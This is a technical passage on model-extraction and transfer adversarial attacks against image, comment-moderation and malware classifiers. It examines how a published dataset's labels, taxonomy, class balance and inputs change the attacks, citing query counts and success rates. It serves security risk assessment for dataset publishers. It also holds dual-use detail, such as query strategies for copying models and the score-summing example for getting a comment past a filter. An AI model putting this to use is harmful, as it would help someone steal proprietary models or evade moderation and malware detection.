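Knockoff Nets, an attack that Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019, uses real images that may be unrelated to the deployed model's task. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes an attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture, training data or purpose, or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the model photographs from ImageNet, receives a full set of scores for each and trains a substitute on the photographs and scores, starting from a publicly available pre-trained network.

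A bird classifier's output for a photograph of a truck is still useful to an attacker, because the classifier spreads its scores over the bird species in a way that depends on the shapes and textures it responds to. An attacker who sees only the top label loses most of this information.

In the random version of the attack, the attacker picks images from the collection at random. In the adaptive version, the attacker uses the deployed model's answers to guide later choices, for example by favouring the kinds of image on which the substitute's scores still differ most from the deployed model's. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists the targets, which included classifiers for 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 types of indoor scene and five grades of diabetic eye disease. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks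 on Convolutional Neural Networks*, the attack needs thousands of queries, while later methods that generate their own images need millions. Jagielski and colleagues classify it as an attack meant to achieve accuracy on the task rather than agreement with the deployed model.

An attacker can also use active learning to choose which inputs to query. They query a first batch, train the substitute, then query the inputs it classifies with the least confidence and train it again. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models that returned only labels. For two-class linear models, 827 queries on average gave more than 99% agreement, while Lowd and Meek's older search method needed about 2,050. For neural networks, active learning was hardly better than random queries, and the attacks needed 108,200 queries per model to reach 99.16% agreement on test data.

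Their queries came from the whole space of possible inputs, most of which look nothing like real data. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the approach later known as ActiveThief, selects its queries from unlabelled public data instead. Its substitute models reached high agreement with the target deep networks on test inputs after querying them with 10% to 30% of the available data. For the news site's 100,000 comments, that would be 10,000 to 30,000 queries.

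### What the answers add to the published labels

Jagielski and colleagues made the comparison most relevant to someone who already has a labelled dataset. Their target model had 193 million weights and was trained on 1 billion private Instagram images. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, its first choice was correct for 84.2% of images, and its top five choices included the correct class for 97.2%.

They trained the same kind of substitute on ImageNet images twice, once with the published labels and once with the deployed model's scores. In some runs they queried the deployed model on only 10% of the images, about 130,000, and used the rest for a side task that needs no labels, predicting whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The table gives top-five task accuracy and then top-five agreement for the larger of their two substitutes.

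| Images used | Published labels | Deployed model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.50% / 84.96% | 84.81% / 86.36% |
| 10%, plus rotation task on the rest | 85.10% / 86.29% | 86.17% / 88.16% |
| All 1.3 million | 93.70% / 95.11% | 94.26% / 96.24% |

The scores improved results in every row, but the published labels had already produced most of the agreement. With the full dataset, 1.3 million queries raised agreement by 1.13 percentage points and accuracy by 0.56. Results barely changed when the model returned only its five highest scores. This gain may not be worth the cost for an attacker who pays for each query, although Jagielski and colleagues point out that one point of first-choice accuracy was about a year's progress on this benchmark.

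When a release contains only inputs, the attacker has no published labels to use in place of queries. Jagielski and colleagues simulated this case with CIFAR-10 by giving the attacker all 50,000 images from the deployed model's training set without their labels. The deployed model's accuracy was 95.75%. They compared an attacker who trained a substitute only on the queried images with one who used MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that also guesses labels for the unqueried images and trains the substitute on those guesses.

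| Queries | Queried images only: accuracy / agreement | MixMatch: accuracy / agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% / 53.61% | 87.98% / 88.79% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% / 73.96% | 90.63% / 91.39% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% / 87.37% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

With MixMatch, 250 queries produced a better copy than 4,000 queries without it. Results were similar on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, where a copy made with 250 queries was 95.82% accurate and agreed with the deployed model 96.38% of the time. The deployed model itself was 97.36% accurate. The attacker can use the unqueried images to learn which images resemble one another, and so needs the deployed model's answers mainly to label the groups. Limiting queries therefore offers less protection once the inputs are public.

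### Why exact copies are rare

Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero everywhere except inside one tiny box of the input space. If $k$ features determine the box and each can take $p$ values, there are $p^k$ possible boxes, and a query that misses rules out only one of them. Pixels have 256 brightness levels, so three pixels already give about 16.8 million possibilities. A network trained for a practical task need not contain such a box, but this worst case shows that no attack can guarantee functional equivalence for every network with a modest number of queries. Even with the weights of both networks, checking that they are equivalent is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases.

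Randomness in training is a more ordinary obstacle. Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, and graphics processors can round the same calculation differently from one run to the next. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Their models were about 90% accurate on it. They gave the attacker the deployed model's exact training inputs and settings, and trained ten substitutes on the deployed model's answers in each condition.

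| Inputs used to measure agreement | Same starting weights and order | Different starting weights and order |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Even when the processor's rounding was the only possible source of difference, the copies labeled 6.3% of test images differently from the original. Their labels differed far more often on adversarial examples, which matter to an attacker who wants to mislead the deployed model. Agreement was highest on typical examples of a class. In a related analysis, nearly all of the 90 models gave the same label to the more typical half of the test images.

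*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the highest agreement reached by an attacker with full access to the training data and settings. A substitute trained with 4,000 queries reached 97.61% in Jagielski and colleagues' own SVHN test, so 93.4% is not a general limit. The limit presumably depends on how many inputs lie close to a border between classes, where small differences in training can change the label.

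### Inputs the deployed model may have memorised

Querying the deployed model with its own training inputs exposes fewer of its mistakes than querying it with new ones, though this is based on reasoning rather than an experimental result. Suppose the comment filter correctly classifies 99% of the comments it was trained on and 90% of new ones. A thousand queries from the training part would expose about ten mistakes, and a thousand from the test part would expose about a hundred.

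Memorised answers can also mislead. If the moderators wrongly labelled a harmless comment as abusive and the filter memorised that label, the filter may classify that comment as abusive and very similar ones as acceptable. A substitute trained on the memorised answer could learn a rule that the filter doesn't follow. Scores may not reveal the problem, since a model often gives a memorised input a score close to 1.

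There is indirect evidence that overfitted models respond differently to their training data than to new data. In *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given input was in the training data, on 910 public image classifiers. The attack worked better on models that overfitted more, meaning those with a larger gap between their performance on training data and on new data. This doesn't establish how much the difference in responses harms extraction.

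In Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the substitute shared many of the deployed model's errors even though every query came from the training set. With 4,000 queries, the agreement and error rates imply that both models were wrong on at least 2.5% of test images, more than half of the 4.25% that the deployed model got wrong. But models trained on the same images may fail on the same difficult cases whatever labels they learn from. The test didn't include a substitute trained on the published labels for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the queries from that of the shared images.

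### Public models and the limits of agreement

In most studies of extraction, the researchers train the deployed model themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that these targets are often less accurate than they need to be. In well-known papers on extraction and membership inference, classifiers for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the public models that Zhang and colleagues collected.

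The target's quality affected how well extraction worked. Extraction was less effective on more accurate targets among public models built for good performance, but more effective on more accurate targets among the weaker models from security research. Results from a poorly trained target may therefore be a poor guide to how extraction would work on a well-trained product. Contrary to an earlier finding, using a larger and more complex substitute did not help.

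Zhang and colleagues also report that extraction was ineffective against a network with 145 million weights. Size alone can't be the reason, since Jagielski and colleagues succeeded against a larger, Instagram-trained network. But they used a different test for success, in which the substitute only had to do better than one trained on the published labels.

Substitutes can also differ from one another even when each has high agreement with the deployed model. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied how much substitutes can vary while matching the deployed model about equally well. For three prediction tasks on US census data, they trained a network on 60% of the records and used another 20% to extract a substitute. They then created variants by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of the substitute's neurons, with 5,000 variants at each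 level.

With Knockoff Nets extraction, agreement with the deployed model stayed above 91% on all three tasks. Baltz and colleagues measured the differences among the variants by discrepancy and ambiguity. Discrepancy is the share of people for whom the most divergent variant gives a different answer from the reference model, and ambiguity is the share for whom at least one variant does. The figures below cover both of their extraction methods, with at most 3% of neurons switched off.

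| Prediction | Discrepancy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 8% to 10% | 20% to 74% |
| In employment | 3.8% to 5% | 28% to 65% |
| Same home as a year ago | close to 0% | 40% to 100% |

The ambiguity figures depend heavily on the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants differed from the reference for a random 0.1% of people, about 99% of people would receive a different answer from at least one variant. That would explain how ambiguity can reach 100% on a task where no single variant differs much from the reference.

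Discrepancy is more informative for an attacker, who will normally use one substitute. Its size is unsurprising, since two substitutes that each agree with the deployed model on 95% of people can disagree with each other on up to 10%. Baltz and colleagues made all the variants from one extraction per task and method, so they measured the spread around a single substitute. Jagielski and colleagues had instead repeated the training.

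This variation may not matter to an attacker who only wants similar average accuracy. It matters more if the attacker needs the substitute to make the same decision as the original about a particular person. The variants also differed in measures of how equally they treated Black and white people in the census data, so a copy that usually agrees with the original can still distribute its errors differently between groups.

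## How the label taxonomy affects the attack

In most experiments so far, the substitute had the same classes as the deployed model. An attacker who trains on a released dataset has to start from the classes the dataset's publisher chose, which may differ from the deployed model's.

### What a list of classes reveals

Suppose the news site had labelled its comments "acceptable", "spam", "insult" or "threat". An attacker who reads the list learns that the site separates insults from threats and probably has no separate class for medical misinformation. If the definitions require a threat to name a victim, the attacker also learns that a violent comment naming nobody lies close to the border of that class.

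Many taxonomies also arrange their classes in a tree, where "insult" and "threat" might both belong to "abusive". Neighbouring classes tend to resemble each other, so a smaller change to the input can make a classifier confuse them. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) tested this by fine-tuning the same photo classifier on different sets of 50 bird species. The more alike the species in a set, the less accurate the classifier was after an attack of at most five steps. The attack used the classifier's own gradients, so the result doesn't measure how well attacks transfer from a substitute.

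An attacker can also use the tree to choose which error to aim for. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) describes an attack that considers only wrong labels within a chosen distance of the correct one, and grades errors by the same distance measure. On the news site, labeling a threat as an insult would be a minor error, while labeling it as an acceptable comment would be a serious one.

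### Coarser, finer and partly overlapping classes

If the public dataset and the target model use the same labels, as some public comment datasets and a deployed toxicity service do, the attacker can use the substitute's scores without converting them. A label with the same name may still cover different content in each, because the owner may have changed its definition since the dataset was released.

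The deployed model's classes may also be coarser than the published ones. Suppose the filter only separates "acceptable" from "abusive", while the substitute has learned "acceptable", "insult" and "threat". The attacker can convert one into the other by adding up scores:

$$p(\text{abusive}) = p(\text{insult}) + p(\text{threat})$$

The table shows a comment and three altered versions of it, with the substitute's scores.

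| Version | Acceptable | Insult | Threat | Top label | Abusive (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | insult | 0.80 |
| First | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | threat | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | acceptable | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | acceptable | 0.45 |

The first version changes the substitute's top label, but a filter with two labels would still classify the comment as abusive. In the second, "acceptable" has the highest single score, but the scores for the two abusive classes add up to 0.60. Only the third would get past a filter whose scores matched the substitute's. An attacker who doesn't know that the filter has only two labels might stop at the first.

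When the deployed model's classes are finer than the published ones, a substitute trained on the published labels can't help with attacks that depend on the finer distinctions. For example, a substitute trained with a single "abusive" class can help an attacker get a threat classified as acceptable, but not as an insult, because it doesn't score threats and insults separately and so provides no gradient from one to the other.

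Partly overlapping taxonomies share some classes, but each also has classes that the other lacks. Class overlap is the fraction of classes that the substitute and the deployed model have in common. If this fraction is low, the attacker may push an input towards a class that the deployed model doesn't have.

### Learning the classes by querying

An attacker with query access can learn much about how the deployed model's labels match the dataset's by sending a few inputs from each published class and counting the labels the model returns. If the model labels both insults and threats "abusive", its labels are coarser than the dataset's. If it gives three different labels to comments that the dataset labels "insult", its labels are probably finer, though ordinary mistakes can produce a similar result.

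Rare classes are harder to find by querying the model. If a class accounts for a share $p$ of the answers, $n$ independent queries miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a class that makes up 0.1% of answers, the probability of missing it is 37% after 1,000 queries and 5% after 3,000. Documentation doesn't always list the classes that queries miss. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, mention a commercial provider that gave only a lower bound on the number of classes in many of its models.

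Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, tested attacks in which the substitute and deployed models have no classes in common. They divided 30 groups of ImageNet classes between the substitutes and the deployed models, 15 each. They sent the deployed models images from the substitutes' classes and recorded the top labels in a table they call a class correspondence matrix. The deployed models often labelled photos of lizards "snake", for instance. The pattern was much the same across network architectures, and intuitive enough that an attacker might guess it without any queries.

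To make the deployed model answer "snake", the attacker alters an image so that the substitute's internal representation of it resembles its representation of a lizard. Attacks that targeted the substitute's final output worked much worse. Inkawhich and colleagues had expected this because the deployed model doesn't share the substitute's exact class boundaries.

They tested this on two divisions of ImageNet and on models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place. The table averages their results over the class pairs they attacked, which they chose for their strong correspondence. They used only images that the deployed model had classified correctly and allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels.

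| Substitute's class and intended label | Pairs | Any wrong label | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, many related groups on both sides | 11 | 63.5% | 32.5% |
| ImageNet, fewer related groups | 10 | 54.5% | 21.1% |
| Places365, same class in both | 8 | 88.8% | 43.7% |
| Places365, related class only | 12 | 83.7% | 26.4% |

On Places365, having the same class in both models made little difference to whether the attack caused an error, but it mattered a good deal for whether the attacker got the label they wanted. A strong correspondence between two differently named classes didn't guarantee success either. The deployed models often labelled boats as large vehicles, yet attacks that used "boat" to obtain "large vehicle" succeeded only 2.1% of the time in the first test.

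### When the attacker cannot query

Richards and colleagues studied an attacker who sees none of the model's outputs and has only one attempt, because a failure would alert the owner. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a model to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs might want to mislead the model but can't query it, and medicine has several competing ways of classifying pain.

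Richards and colleagues varied class overlap and data overlap separately. The target and substitute models each learned half of a dataset's classes (50 for CIFAR-100), so they could share few classes or all of them while each still learned the same number. Within the shared classes, the models had 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training images in common. Each model trained on half the original data, which kept the amount constant but makes the results hard to compare with those of other studies.

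They trained both models from scratch for every combination, repeated each experiment five times with a new random choice of shared classes and images, and averaged the results. They attacked the substitute with up to 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent and measured success by how much the deployed model's accuracy fell on test images from the shared classes.

The next table gives the correlation between attack success and each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 means that success rises linearly with overlap, and −1 means that it falls linearly. Mini-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

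| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, attacks tended to succeed less often when the models shared more data, and on CIFAR-100 they tended to succeed less often when the models shared more classes. Both results are the opposite of what would be expected, and Richards and colleagues have no explanation for them. Shared classes were the stronger factor in both ten-class datasets, and shared data was the stronger factor in both 100-class datasets. However, four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers also used different networks and training times.

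The correlations don't show how large the effects were, or that some results were irregular. On Mini-ImageNet, the success rate was 35% when the models shared half their classes and 75% of the data within those classes, higher than at any neighbouring combination.

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results varied more between the five runs when the models shared fewer classes. An attacker with one attempt has to plan for a poor result, so an attack that might achieve anything from 10% to 60% can be less useful than one that reliably achieves 30%. Some of the variation between runs may come from testing only on the shared classes, because with two shared classes the result depends heavily on which two they are.

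When Richards and colleagues applied robust training to both models on Mini-ImageNet, the deployed model was up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than an ordinary one. This disadvantage grew as the class overlap fell. Fenaux and colleagues, whose models shared all their classes, found that defended models lost far less accuracy than undefended ones. The size of the changes to the images may partly explain the disagreement. Robust training usually protects only against changes about as large as those used in training, and Richards and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, or about 77 of 255 brightness levels.

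### Hiding classes at random

An ordinary attack often takes the easiest way out. If the substitute knows two similar breeds of dog, the attack turns one into the other, which achieves nothing if the deployed model doesn't know the second breed. Richards and colleagues designed a masked attack to prevent this. Before each calculation, it hides a random selection of the substitute's classes by multiplying their outputs by zero:

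$$\delta_j = \delta_{j-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(M_j \cdot g(x+\delta_{j-1}),\, y)\big)$$

Here $M_j$ is the $j$-th random mask, $g$ the substitute and $\delta$ the change to the image. The other symbols mean the same as in projected gradient descent. The attack limits each $\delta_j$ to the permitted range and averages over $T$ masks:

$$\delta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathrm{clip}(\delta_j, -\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

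A change that works only when one particular wrong class is available adds little to the average. The researchers used 100 masks for each of 250 steps.

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the number of shared classes had almost no effect on this attack's success, which rose steadily with the amount of shared data. The attacker mainly gains predictability, because they can simulate the worst case, with few shared classes and no shared data, on their own computers and treat the result as a rough minimum. This minimum comes from experiments, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for a new dataset.

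Richards and colleagues always gave both models the same architecture, and they allowed image changes that would be easy to see in most photographs. On ImageNet they had the resources for only one run of each of a few combinations, so they couldn't measure variation between runs. Their class overlaps were also simpler than most real ones. Each class either appeared in both models with the same definition or was missing from one, and no class in one model was a broader version of a class in the other.

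### Matching labels on commercial services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, encountered all of these mismatches when they attacked four commercial image services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They trained substitutes on only ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 images per class. They varied the substitute's architecture, depth and training and used nine attack algorithms, for 180 settings. In each setting, they generated adversarial examples from the same 200 photographs.

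The services don't use ImageNet's labels, so the researchers first had to decide what counted as an error. As Mao and colleagues explain, a service might call a weapon a "gun" (a narrower class), a baseball "sports" (a broader one) or a microphone by its Chinese name. Services also return several labels at once. For each local class $c$, the researchers sent unaltered photographs to the service, read the answers and picked out by hand the set $M_c$ of labels they would accept. A service's response $P$, a list of labels $l$ with scores $s$, matches the class if

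$$\exists\,(l,s)\in P:\; s>\sigma \;\text{ and }\; l\in M_c$$

The threshold $\sigma$ was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, which attach low scores to many of their labels. An adversarial example counts as misclassified if no accepted label in the response scores above the threshold.

For one photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Suppose an attack lowers "Baseball" to 30% and leaves the other scores unchanged. The attack succeeds if the dictionary accepts only "Baseball", but fails if it also accepts "Sports", as the researchers' dictionary did. Someone evading a search for baseball pictures would prefer the first criterion, while someone hiding that a picture shows sport would need the second.

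The measured misclassification rate will be too low if the dictionary is too broad and too high if it is too narrow. The entry for "engine" was broad enough to include "Van" and "Car". Mao and colleagues argue that this did little to weaken their conclusions, because the misclassification rates were still substantial.

The table gives averages over the 162 settings that used ResNet substitutes. The second column of figures shows how often the service returned the wrong class that the substitute had predicted. For the last column, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1 and kept the first pattern that fooled the substitute.

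| Service | Misclassified | Substitute's wrong class returned | Misclassified with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

These rates include photographs the services would have mislabeled without any attack. Mao and colleagues plot the services' accuracy on unaltered images and call it similar across the four, but they don't state the error rates. With similar accuracy, ordinary errors can't explain most of the gap between Google and Aliyun, though they could make up a fair part of Aliyun's 6.4%. The researchers also warn against ranking the services, because the figures depend on ten classes and a separate handmade dictionary for each service.

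Aliyun's responses included the substitute's wrong class more often than they omitted the correct one. This is possible because a single response can contain both classes, which is more likely with a broad label dictionary.

The random patterns did better than the average attack, although the attacker made them without the substitute's gradients. Several of the nine algorithms are designed to keep the change small, which lowers the average, while the random patterns change every pixel by the maximum allowed. Mao and colleagues found that the overall size of the change was closely related to misclassification. The fast gradient sign method, which also changes every pixel by the full amount, was among the best algorithms. Much of the effect on these services may therefore have come from strong noise, which requires little knowledge of their taxonomies.

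In a second test, Mao and colleagues avoided the matching problem by attacking the three services that classify faces as male or female, so the substitute and target models had the same two labels. On average, the services misclassified 2.8% to 8.2% of the altered female faces and 3.6% to 11.7% of the male ones. The attack wasn't especially effective even with identical labels, but the two tests can't be compared directly because they used different tasks and photographs.

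### Malware families without a common taxonomy

Antivirus companies sort malicious programs into families, groups of files derived from the same source code, but they have never agreed on a common list of families. According to *Shedding Light on the Targeted Victim Profiles of Malicious Downloaders* (2022), their labels differ because companies use different names for the same family, some divide families more finely than others, and some assign files to the wrong family.

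*Beyond Labeling* (2019) compared two labelling schemes on 1,196 malicious files. One used YARA rules, which are patterns for recognising a family, and the other combined the verdicts of about 60 antivirus products. The schemes shared only three family names. On average, the files in a YARA family had 4.2 different antivirus labels, and the files with a given antivirus label came from 1.5 YARA families. The antivirus labels are therefore more detailed, but they don't simply subdivide the YARA families, because some labels span more than one family.

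Merging the names doesn't solve the problem. For *MOTIF* (2021), Joyce, Amlani and colleagues collected files whose families experts had identified in published reports. They recorded 595 names for 4,369 files before resolving aliases. A majority vote of antivirus products gave the right family for 62.10% of the files in the final dataset, and AVClass, a widely used label-merging tool, did so for 46.78%. *ClarAVy* (2025) found that for 18.64% of these files, no product had given the correct name. *AndroTruth* (2025) points out that label-merging tools may pass on a mistake when several products make it.

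An attacker who trains on a public malware dataset may therefore get family labels that match no company's product, and would need a table of aliases even to measure how well the substitute agrees with the target. This makes it harder to copy a family classifier, but has less effect on copying a detector, which only has to separate malicious files from harmless ones. According to *ClarAVy*, antivirus products prioritize detection over family names.

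### What coarser labels would change

A publisher could merge "insult" and "threat" into "abusive" before releasing the comments. An attacker could still use the merged labels to train a substitute model that separates abusive from acceptable comments, which is all that most people trying to get past a comment filter need.

Coarser labels would make it harder for an attacker to get a threat classified as an insult, or to copy a model that distinguishes the two. They might also hinder attacks between the coarse classes. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that tries every fine label outside the correct coarse class, one at a time, until one works. An attacker with merged labels has fewer labels to try.

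Merging the published labels gives less protection if the deployed model answers queries with fine labels, because the attacker can send it the released comments and recover the distinctions that the publisher removed. An attacker without query access could relabel the comments by hand. Merging the published labels also does not move the deployed model's decision boundaries, so closely spaced classes remain as fragile as before. To change that, the owner would have to make the product's classes coarser too.

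None of these experiments merged the labels in a release and then measured how well attacks transferred. Richards and colleagues came closest, but they removed whole classes instead of merging them, and on CIFAR-100 attacks tended to succeed more often when the models shared fewer classes. So a publisher can't assume that a less complete taxonomy will lower an attacker's average success. The case for merging is strongest when the harm comes from confusing one fine class with another and outsiders never see the product's fine labels. An example is a company's internal tool that chooses its response to malware by family.

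## How the dataset's inputs, size and splits affect the attack

Even with the right classes, an attacker needs suitable inputs. According to *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), the quality of an extracted substitute depends on its architecture, the inputs available for queries and how the attacker chooses among them. A released dataset supplies the inputs, and its size, class balance, feature code, splits and dates can change the result.

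### Similarity to the deployed model's data

In *MAZE*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) ran Knockoff Nets against four image classifiers, querying each one with the training images of a different public dataset. They also tried querying with random noise. The table gives the substitute's accuracy as a fraction of the deployed model's.

| Deployed model's task | Images used as queries | Result with images | Result with noise |
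|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | MNIST digits | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The paper's background section gives 0.41 for attacking the clothing model with digits, but in its results that is the figure for noise.

Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the poor result on clothing to how different digits and clothes look. That can't be the whole explanation, because the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 don't look like house numbers or traffic signs either. Variety may matter as much as resemblance. CIFAR-10 photographs contain many colours, textures and shapes, while MNIST images all show white strokes on black, which would reveal little about how a clothing classifier handles fabric or filled outlines. The experiment didn't separate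 the two explanations. The house-number result is also weaker evidence than it seems, since noise alone reached 0.82.

A general photo collection may not be the best choice for specialised tasks. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) considers public images of the same modality (the same kind of scan) the natural choice for an attacker, because hospitals keep their patients' images confidential. In QueryWise, the paper's method, the attacker queries the deployed model on some of these images and also trains the substitute on the rest, using guessed labels.

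### Number of examples

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) reports how agreement grows with the number of queries. In its Knockoff Nets baseline, the attacker sent ImageNet photographs and saw only the top label.

| Deployed model | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 35.4% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 15.0% | 35.0% | 55.0% |

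For both datasets, agreement was about 55% after the attacker had made 1,000 queries per class. Two datasets are too few to establish a rule, but a model with more classes plausibly has more decision boundaries for the attacker to learn.

Dataset size can matter less to an attacker who only wants adversarial examples. In Demontis and colleagues' digit test, a fifth of the images was enough to produce similar error rates.

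### Class balance

If threats make up 1% of the news site's released comments, an attacker who sends the filter 10,000 randomly chosen comments learns how it handles only about 100 threats. If the release includes labels, the attacker can use them to pick more threats, up to the number in the release.

Class balance also affects where a model draws the border between classes. Let $\pi$ be the share of abusive comments in the substitute's training data and $\pi'$ the share in the deployed model's. If both models' scores are accurate probabilities for their own data, and abusive comments look alike in both datasets, a comment that the substitute scores $p$ gets a score $p'$ from the deployed model, where

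$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the publisher released equal numbers of both classes, but only 1% of the filter's own training comments were abusive. A comment that the substitute scores 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1/99 gives the filter's odds of 0.091, which correspond to a score of 0.083, so the comment appears on the site. Since the multiplier is the same for every comment, any change that lowers one model's score also lowers the other's. The attacker would only misjudge how large a change they need, and could correct that with a few queries.

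Rare classes are a more lasting problem, because the attacker may have too few examples to learn them. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public malware dataset with 6,787 malware families. Twelve of these account for 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 have five files or fewer. The baseline classifier identified the right family for 68% of test files, but the average was only 40% when every family had equal weight. A substitute trained on this dataset would probably have the same weakness, but an antivirus company's model trained on a larger private collection might not.

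### Extraction without a dataset

In data-free extraction, the attacker has no real inputs and trains a second network, the generator, to make them. The generator $G_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The attacker trains it to produce images on which the deployed model $f$ and the substitute $g_\theta$ disagree, and trains the substitute to remove the disagreement:

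$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[D\big(f(G_\phi(z)),\, g_\theta(G_\phi(z))\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the divergence between the two models' scores, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random inputs. Once the substitute matches the deployed model on one kind of image, the generator has to produce another kind on which they differ.

To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement $L$ changes with each pixel, which depends on the deployed model's hidden weights. Kariyappa and colleagues' attack, MAZE, estimates this by querying an image $x$ and several slightly altered copies:

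$$\hat\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{d\,\big(L(x+h u_i)-L(x)\big)}{h}\,u_i$$

In this formula, $d$ is the number of values in the image, $h$ is a small step and each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1. With $m = 10$ directions, each image used to train the generator requires 11 queries. MAZE uses another five queries on images for the substitute, so 11 of every 16 queries only improve the generator, and an attacker with a suitable dataset doesn't need them.

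MAZE reached 0.91 to 0.99 of the deployed model's accuracy on the four tasks in the first table, but used 30 million queries for each. On traffic signs, Knockoff Nets did slightly better with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. MAZE also needs the deployed model to return scores. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that returning only top labels would make the attack harder but might not prevent it.

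A generator may also keep producing images of only a few classes. To counter this, *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the generator a separate branch for each class and penalises it when the substitute doesn't assign an image to the intended class. On MNIST, the substitute was 97.82% accurate when the deployed model returned scores and 83.95% accurate when it returned labels. On CIFAR-10, the figures were only 25.15% and 20.35%.

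The CIFAR-10 substitute was still useful for making adversarial examples. With an iterated fast gradient sign method, 59.71% of its examples misled the deployed model, compared with 59.18% for a substitute trained on the deployed model's own training images. Without access to scores, the rate fell to 28.42%. Architecture mattered more than real data here, since a substitute from the same family of networks as the deployed model reached 93.13%. The attack again needed many queries. Against a tutorial model for MNIST that Zhou and colleagues hosted on Microsoft Azure, the success rate levelled off after 2 million queries when the attacker could see scores and 20 million when it could see only labels.

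Attackers can now use a pretrained image generator instead of training one from scratch. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted a commercially available type of image generator with "a photo of a" followed by each class name. They trained a substitute on the resulting images, then sent some of them to the deployed model and continued training the substitute on its top labels. On CIFAR-10, the substitute was 80.6% accurate before any queries, 81.5% after 5,000 and 87.9% after 200,000, while the deployed model was about 93% accurate. With 5,000 queries, MAZE and four other data-free attacks stayed below 13% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

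The result was weaker with more classes. On CIFAR-100, Shi and colleagues' substitute reached 45.5% accuracy without queries and 60.5% with 150,000 queries, while the deployed model reached 79.9%.

Their attack is data-free only in that the attacker holds no dataset, since the image generator was trained on a huge collection of real pictures. The attacker also needs the class names, which a published taxonomy supplies. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a pre-trained generator without class names or hand-written prompts. According to Wang and Luan, data-free extraction now extends beyond images, but an attacker copying a malware detector can't expect an ordinary picture generator to help.

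Results for data-free attacks with few queries vary between papers. Thesia and Suthar report that one such attack, DFME, reached 25.1% agreement with a CIFAR-10 model after 2,000 top-label queries. Shi and colleagues measured 10.5% accuracy for the same attack after 5,000. The deployed models differed, but the gap is wide enough to make either paper's results for few queries uncertain.

### What a real dataset saves

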